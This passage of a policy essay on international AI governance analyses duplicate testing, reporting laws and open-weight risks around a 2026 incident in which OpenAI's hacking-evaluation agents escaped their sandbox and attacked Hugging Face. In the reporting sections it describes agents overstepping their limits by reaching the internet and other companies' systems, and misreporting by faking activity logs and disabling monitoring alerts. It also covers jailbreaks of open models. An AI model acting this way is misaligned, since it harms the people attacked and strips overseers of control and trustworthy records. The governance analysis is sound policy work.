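Even with good mutual recognition, some duplicate testing is worthwhile because two institutes may make different mistakes. If each has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4 percent. A third such institute would reduce the chance that all of them miss it to 0.8 percent.

But institutes that share their methods also share some of their errors. Suppose that half of each institute's 20 percent chance of missing the danger comes from a flaw common to all of them, such as a faulty set of questions. Two institutes would then both miss the danger about 11 percent of the time, and adding a third would only lower this to about 10 percent. The wrong file name in the hacking puzzle was such a flaw, because it would have affected every institute that used the puzzle unchanged.

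Countries that use the same test can compare their results, but a flaw in it could make all of them wrong. If each country designs its own test, nobody can tell whether a disagreement comes from the model or the test. A sensible compromise would be for each country's institute to run a small common set of tests and spend most of its time on tests the others don't run. Japan might concentrate on attacks in Japanese, for example, and Britain on long hacking tasks.

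Distrust is another reason for countries to duplicate evaluations. Neither the United States nor China will rely on the other's testers, such as CAISI, to decide whether the other's models are safe. This rivalry has some value for other countries. If American and Chinese testers separately find that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two close allies, because rivals are less likely to share methods or motives.

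Duplicating tests is expensive, though. If a full set costs $3 million, ten countries would spend $30 million on each model, and they would compete for the few specialists who understand both AI and virology. If the countries tested one after another for 30 days each, the last would finish after ten months, by which time the developer would probably have a newer model. Each additional institute with access to an unreleased model also increases the risk that someone steals it.

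More tests also produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent institutes has a 5 percent chance of wrongly declaring a safe model dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent. A rule that let any single country block a release worldwide would stop many harmless models. Dangerous models would get through if all ten institutes had to find a model dangerous before it was blocked. It would be better for one alarming result to lead to a quick second test by another institute, with the model on hold in the meantime.

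## One AI incident under several reporting laws

Tests miss some dangers and can themselves cause accidents. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, the models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident to a government depends on how each law defines a reportable incident.

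### What happened and who knew

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The models were working as agents on 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then searched other companies' computers for the answers. No person had told them to. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's attorney general says about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face in an intrusion that lasted two and a half days.

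The known damage was limited. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI (2026) later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face is an American company with a large office in Paris and users all over the world. OpenAI's timeline mentions Hugging Face computers in four unnamed regions, so it is hard to say which countries the hack affected. Two related incidents clearly crossed borders. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal.

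| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage but does not grasp the wider problem |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
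| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI, having notified Hugging Face, tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

The victim knew about the attack before the developer did. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that someone had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed anything. The dates of events inside OpenAI come mostly from the company's own account. Mission Local reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem.

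### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
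- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to bring out this behaviour.

The hack injured nobody and did far less damage than the law's definition of a catastrophe requires, so only deception could make it reportable. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that the hack met all the conditions for reporting on that ground. Public information in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. It was also hard to argue that an attack with little financial harm showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties.

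The exception for evaluations is a weaker reason not to report, because it covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, however, states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Sixteen days later, METR published its finding that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is fairly good evidence of deception. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes a clearer case. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to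 suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Even then, someone would have to decide whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer decides first.

It is also unclear whether the main model exceeded California's compute threshold. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, but that is not enough to tell.

California law gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, although an analysis for the State Assembly counted the 15 days from the incident itself. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15-day deadline was 4 August. If the activity that its staff saw in late May had been reportable, the deadline for reporting it would have passed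 about a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

Even a compulsory report would have given the state little information. It only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. By comparison, Hugging Face's report on the attack was 23 pages long, according to Fortune (2026).

California sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November, under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.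 OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

These are allegations, and some of the 80 incidents may have been trivial. But if the figures are right, the public had heard of only about a third of the incidents, and California's reporting law may not have required OpenAI to report any of them.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition as California's law, so it leaves the same doubts. CSIS gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours. According to Governor Hochul's December 2025 announcement, this period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that takes two weeks to determine this has 17 days in all. The act was not yet in force in July, so OpenAI had no duty under it.

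The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline for the initial report that depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
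| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has half as long to report a cyberattack as a death, which makes sense because an attack may still be spreading and a quick warning lets other people protect themselves. The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so OpenAI had until 25 July if it first made the connection on 20 July.

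If the breach was "serious", the hack fits the EU's second category better than any of California's. But the AI Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If it was already on the European market, OpenAI probably had to report at least GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement.

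The EU's reporting duty had been in force since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 12 days after OpenAI's public statement. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear from this whether the AI Office was one of them.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
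| Did the hack count? | Officials decided it did not, though later evidence of deception makes this less certain | Doubtful, because the definition is the same | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Was the duty in force? | Yes | No, it starts in January 2027 | Yes, but without fines until August 2026 |
| What starts the clock? | Discovery of the incident | The developer's conclusion that an incident occurred | Awareness that the model was involved |
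| Time allowed | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline if the clock started on 20 July | 4 August | 23 July, had the act applied | 25 July |
| Who receives the report? | Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another authority if the danger is imminent | The state, which has set up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

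OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before all three of these deadlines. The longer delay was the ten days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. A shorter deadline would not have reduced that delay, but reports from victims might have. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal that accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, so Hugging Face could have used it before OpenAI knew anything was wrong.

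### What the laws need to have in common

Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, argues that countries can regulate AI differently and still agree on incident reporting, so that each learns from the others' failures. Under the four tests for national rules, the strongest argument for common requirements is that some differences would defeat the purpose of reporting.

Suppose AI agents at six companies in six countries each switch off their monitoring once, without hurting anyone. If every country requires a report only after an injury, no government hears about any of the six cases. If every country also requires reports of near misses, each government receives one report, and they can see the pattern when they combine them. Arnold and Llerena point out that California's definition of a reportable incident requires a developer to know whether a model was deceptive and whether the risk has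 risen, which often takes an investigation to find out. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, even if nobody was harmed.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, drafted suitable terms in 2024. It defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as an incident, and the unauthorised activity in late May as a hazard. The terms are not binding, and people could easily disagree about what is plausible, but a company could apply them without first predicting a catastrophe.

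The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) uses its data to show a rise from about 400 incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Part of the rise may be due to journalists writing far more about AI in 2024. The monitor also misses incidents that companies keep private. It is useful for studying harms that people notice, such as deepfakes, but it cannot replace compulsory reports from AI laboratories.

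Nuclear regulators have used a common severity scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), since 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima were both level 7. An event is rated on harm to people and the environment, failures inside the plant, and the loss of safety layers, and it gets the highest of the three ratings. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. No radiation had escaped, but the event was rated level 3 because so little protection remained.

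An AI scale built this way could rate the Hugging Face hack low for harm and high for lost safeguards, and the higher rating would count. By contrast, three of the four categories in California's law require actual harm.

Each country rates its own accidents on the nuclear scale, and early ratings can be wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then 5, and only after a month at 7. AI ratings would be even less reliable, because no instrument can measure loss of control as a dosimeter measures radiation. Governments could start with three or four broad levels and compare how they would rate the same past incidents, as the testing institutes compared their grading of the same answers.

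**The minimum information.** In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 items, only seven of them mandatory. Under the EU code, companies report the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and their response. California requires much less. A report on the Hugging Face hack that met only California's requirements could omit which model was responsible, which other services its agents had reached, and whether they were still active. Arnold and Llerena would also want to know how long the company took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI's answer to the last question would have disclosed that its staff had seen warning signs in May.

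A common form should also list every country where the incident affected people or computers. Without this list, the authority that receives the report doesn't know whom to warn.

SB 53 lets California pass reports to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the federal government, but not to foreign governments. A warning to Australia would therefore have to go through Washington, and the act doesn't require anyone to send it. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. That provision only permits sharing, and a country whose systems are under attack needs whoever holds the information to be required to share it.

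Countries have had such a duty for nuclear accidents since 1986. After the explosion at Chernobyl, the Soviet Union said nothing in public until radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power plant two days later. Within five months, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident could spread radiation across a border and affect safety in another state, the country where it happened must immediately notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar rule for AI would have required the United States to warn Australia once it knew that OpenAI's agent had entered the Medicare portal.

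### What can stay different

As with test results, it matters little which office receives a report, as long as its staff understand it and can pass it on quickly.

Deadlines can vary within limits. If New York receives a report after three days and forwards it at once, California's 15-day deadline does less harm. But at least one government has to set a short deadline for attacks that are still going on. A company could send a brief notice first and a fuller report once it has stopped the attack, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of its own. California could extend this to foreign rules, so that a company would not have to write the same report three times during an emergency.

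Rules on publishing incident reports can differ too. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. Another country might publish each report in full. But information that people need to protect themselves, such as Hugging Face's advice about access tokens, should come out quickly everywhere.

Penalties are harder to leave entirely to each country. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face this penalty if they fail to. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

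Suppose a company has an incident that nobody else has noticed, and expects to lose $20 million in lawsuits if it reports it. If it stays silent, there is a 30 percent chance that the incident will come out and the company will have to pay the $20 million plus a fine. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost of silence is 30 percent of $21 million, or $6.3 million, so a company that cared only about money would not report. The fine would have to reach about $47 million before reporting became cheaper. Countries can set different penalties, but a very low penalty in one country may leave others without a warning.

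### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China, the countries with the most advanced models, agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. At a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel and hold talks on AI in November, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council to "AI incidents". The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the two governments apparently mean the same thing, but neither statement defines an incident.

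EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a way to warn quickly of serious incidents. He wanted the talks to cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The talks had not yet taken place at that point, and by early December neither side appeared to have announced any result.

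A channel could be most useful for preventing a misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agents had looked for their answers on the servers of a bank in Shanghai, Chinese investigators would have found a sophisticated attack from American computers using stolen credentials. When KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute to imagine a foreign state behind the Hugging Face attack, Chaudhry said people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". Beijing might well have concluded the same and retaliated.

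The US government could not have explained what had happened until 20 July, because OpenAI did not know. The channel therefore has to allow questions as well as warnings, so that the victim's government can ask whether an attack came from a runaway model. The other government then needs a quick way to ask its companies. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), the Singaporean researcher Manoj Harjani identifies the absence of private companies as a gap in the plan. The gap is serious for the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law and so relies largely on what companies volunteer and what states pass on.

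Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel does not require the two sides to trust each other first, only to recognise some shared vulnerabilities. That is true of setting up the channel, but using it takes some trust because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could falsely claim that a model had escaped. The other side would want evidence, such as activity logs. Past channels have failed for simpler reasons. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

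### Why governments and companies stay silent

Countries sometimes have good reason to withhold part of a report. A full account of how the agents broke in could help criminals attack other companies before anyone had fixed the flaws. OpenAI sensibly told the maker of the faulty software first. But a country can warn others that its agents have attacked them, and which services to check, without explaining the method. Military secrets are a harder case. The 1986 nuclear convention lets countries choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would probably need a similar exception, and governments would be tempted to call awkward civilian projects military.

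Liability mainly deters companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI published its reports and then faced investigations and a lawsuit that cites some of its findings. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena two days before OpenAI published its full technical report. A competitor could reasonably conclude that silence is safer. KQED observed in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed such escapes, and that the others' silence did not prove they had avoided them. Meta disclosed one a few days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

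American aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though this does not cover accidents or crimes. AI law could give the same protection to companies that promptly report near misses. Extending the protection to incidents that cause harm would be unfair to victims such as Hugging Face, and it would protect a company that ignored warnings for two months just as much as one that acted on them at once.

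Governments worry about liability too, because admitting that a domestic company's agents attacked a foreign hospital could lead to demands for compensation. The nuclear convention deals only with notification and leaves compensation to other agreements. That is a good precedent, since negotiators would need years to settle who pays for what.

The fear of exposing weaknesses is probably the hardest to overcome between rivals. Beijing would have learned from a report on the Hugging Face hack that OpenAI had an unreleased model with unusual hacking ability and that the company's security had failed to contain it. China would be just as reluctant to reveal the same about one of its own laboratories. Lim and Kok describe American accusations that Chinese companies copy the output of American models. A government that believes this will not want to tell China which laboratory is easy to break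 into.

This fear is the strongest reason for silence when an incident stays inside one laboratory. Once agents have entered a foreign network, the victim already has much of the evidence, as Hugging Face did, and may discover the source. Silence then protects fewer secrets and makes the attack look deliberate. Rival countries could therefore begin with a narrow duty to tell each other when a model from one has entered computers in the other, and leave internal near misses to domestic regulators or to exchanges between allies.

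## Open-weight models and national limits on access

After an incident, a developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Copies work equally well in any country, and no government can recall those held abroad, so a release in one country is in effect a release everywhere.

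According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or take the model back. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the same warning about Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

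### The weakest safeguard

Suppose five countries each have an equally capable model. Four of the models stop 99 percent of harmful requests, and the fifth stops 60 percent. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack and can choose any of them will use the fifth, where 40 percent of requests get through. Raising the standard in the four stricter countries to 99.9 percent would not change that, but raising it to 99 percent in the fifth would cut the share that gets through to 1 percent.

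The gap widens when a user keeps trying. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would succeed at least once 92 percent of the time with the fifth model and 5 percent of the time with one of the others. If the fifth model is open-weight, even the 60 percent figure overstates its protection, because a determined user can remove the safeguards.

But many people don't compare models. Of 1,000 harmful requests, perhaps 900 come from people who use whichever strict chatbot they already have, and 100 from people who look for the weakest model. About 49 requests would then get through. If the four strict models blocked 99.9 percent of harmful requests, about 41 would get through. If the fifth model blocked 99 percent instead, 10 would. Strict national rules somewhat reduce impulsive misuse, but the people who seek out a weak model are probably the most dangerous.

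Something like the fifth model already exists. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which is unusually good at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison needs some caution. But government testers found a similar weakness in another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

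### How many months strict rules buy

The argument weakens if the fifth model is less capable than the others. If it is six months behind, the newest abilities are available only in models with strict safeguards during that time. Blocking 99.9 percent of harmful requests instead of 99 percent then matters again, because it would let through 10 of every 10,000 instead of 100. Once the fifth model catches up, anyone willing to switch models can get the same abilities from the one with the weakest safeguard.

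Researchers usually estimate the gap between open-weight and closed models, which are available only through their developers, by finding when a closed model first did as well as a new open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a general index of ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) compares them on hacking, as AISI did. CAISI (2026) measured both general and hacking ability.

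| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, November 2026) | About 2 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (United States, December 2026) | About 6 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (China, June 2026) | About 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China, August 2026) | 6 to 7 |

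AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed since then. Barry's figure for the newer GLM-5.3 makes it less clear that the narrowing has continued, but it comes from different tests. All these estimates use publicly available closed models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. None of the estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

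Open-weight models that trail closed ones by only a few months can also be much weaker on the hardest tasks. In the joint British and American test, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 20 of 41 tasks on average, while the open-weight Kimi K3 achieved it on none. But open-weight models make repeated attempts cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

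How much a delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. Fasano and colleagues describe how trusted defenders had Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026 and used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They judge that GLM-5.3 had similar strengths about five months later. But finding a flaw helps little if the repair reaches users late. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying repairs that had not yet reached users. Five months would probably help much less against an engineered pathogen, because hospitals and vaccine makers cannot prepare for an unknown disease as quickly as a company can repair its software.

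### Chinese models inside American companies

Open-weight models also spread through ordinary business. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, following a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

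Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that an Airbnb assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. The assistant runs on computers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A government that wanted to stop this use would have had no shipment to seize or contract to cancel. Customers may not know that a product uses a Chinese model, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from.

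The committee chairs compare this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send any data back to the developer. But the model keeps the behavior it learned in training, including any refusals on political topics that China's content standard encouraged.

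The chairs are more persuasive about misuse. They cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea has had a law on frontier models since January, but a law aimed at developers can't stop an attacker who has already downloaded a model. The chairs also say that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

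Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating an inventory of the AI components in a product. A government may reasonably choose its own suppliers, but keeping Qwen out of a power company does not stop an attacker from using GLM-5.3 against that company. Banning American developers from publishing weights would not help much either. It would have kept Amazon's Ergo off the internet, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher, would still be available to everyone.

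### When the United States blocked foreign users

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to a model that its developer still controlled. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted defenders. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version.

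The order covered every country and even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa would have lost access, while an American tourist in Paris would have kept it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

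The concern was that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, shown how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did almost nothing to stop attackers, who could use another model, while defenders lost a useful tool. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning.

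On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026), and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models.

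The legal basis for the order was doubtful. One of the rules the department cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied equally to a hospital in Toronto. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt over the internet never receives the model, so it is hard to argue that the company has exported it. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior official told Congress other agencies had not reviewed the order, and that the law did not require them to.

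Allies objected quickly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports that the European Commission accepted that powerful models raise serious security concerns, but its spokesperson said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for AI sovereignty from French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella. Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures classed the order as "certainly harmful" in its entry *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos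 5* (2026).

According to an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it is more likely that officials were trying to deal with a safety problem than acting against Europe, and that they used export control because no other legal tool was immediately available. That seems plausible, particularly since Americans lost access to the models too. But foreign users lost access whatever the motive, and Axios reports that this weakened allies' cyber defences.

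In the earlier example of two countries, the lenient country harmed the strict one, but strictness can also harm other countries, as this safety measure did. It may even have weakened safeguards abroad, by giving foreign companies a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) thinks the order undermined the administration's own plan to export American AI.

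The protection would also have been short-lived. Less than six months after the order, Amazon published Ergo's weights for anyone to download, and Ergo matches Fable 5 on Raschka's index. The index measures general ability, so Ergo may still be worse at hacking.

A government that finds a serious flaw in a model's safeguards may still need to act within hours. It would treat other countries more fairly if it explained the danger to allied testing institutes and restricted the model for everyone until the developer fixed the flaw. It would also be fairer to set a date for the restriction to lapse unless new evidence supported it. The food agreement's rule on provisional measures is similar.

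### What other countries gain from open release

The June order strengthened one of the oldest arguments for open weights, that nobody can take them away. Few countries can build their own frontier models instead. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries.

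Open models also serve people whom large companies neglect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, but these examples don't depend on its opinions.

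Independent researchers also benefit, because some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. A university in Nairobi can examine an open model without asking a company in California for permission. But it usually can't examine everything. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included all the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

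Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because a company full of AI engineers is much better placed than a district hospital to use a new model for its defence.

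Most of these benefits do not require the most dangerous models. Cassava models and Māori speech models could not help anyone attack a bank or misuse a pathogen. GLM-5.3 would not fit on a farmer's phone, because its 320 billion parameters take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each. The conflict is over the few models that are both very capable and very useful, such as one that a poor country's government would like to use to find flaws in its own hospital software. A general ban on open weights would also ban the small models, which would not improve safety.

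### Common safeguards without a ban

The first common safeguard should be to test the model in the form an attacker could obtain. For a closed model, testers can reasonably count the developer's filters and monitoring as part of its safety. For an open-weight model, they should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and measure what the model can do without them. If the result is below a shared dangerous-capability threshold, as it would be for nearly all open models, the developer can publish the weights with no further conditions.

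A single release does no harm if an equally dangerous model is already available, but a rule based only on this comparison could let risk build up over successive releases. Suppose that a novice succeeds at a dangerous task 5 percent of the time with the best available model, and that the rule permits any release that raises this rate by no more than 3 percentage points. After ten such releases, the rate could reach 35 percent without any developer breaking the rule. A common standard therefore also needs an absolute limit.

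Developers could release models near the threshold in stages. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Anthropic's tests a month later suggest that the delay did not produce strong safeguards, and two weeks is a short time to repair software. A longer delay would help more if the partners included defenders in Kenya and Brazil as well as in the countries that build the models. Otherwise, poorer countries would get the model at the same time as criminals.

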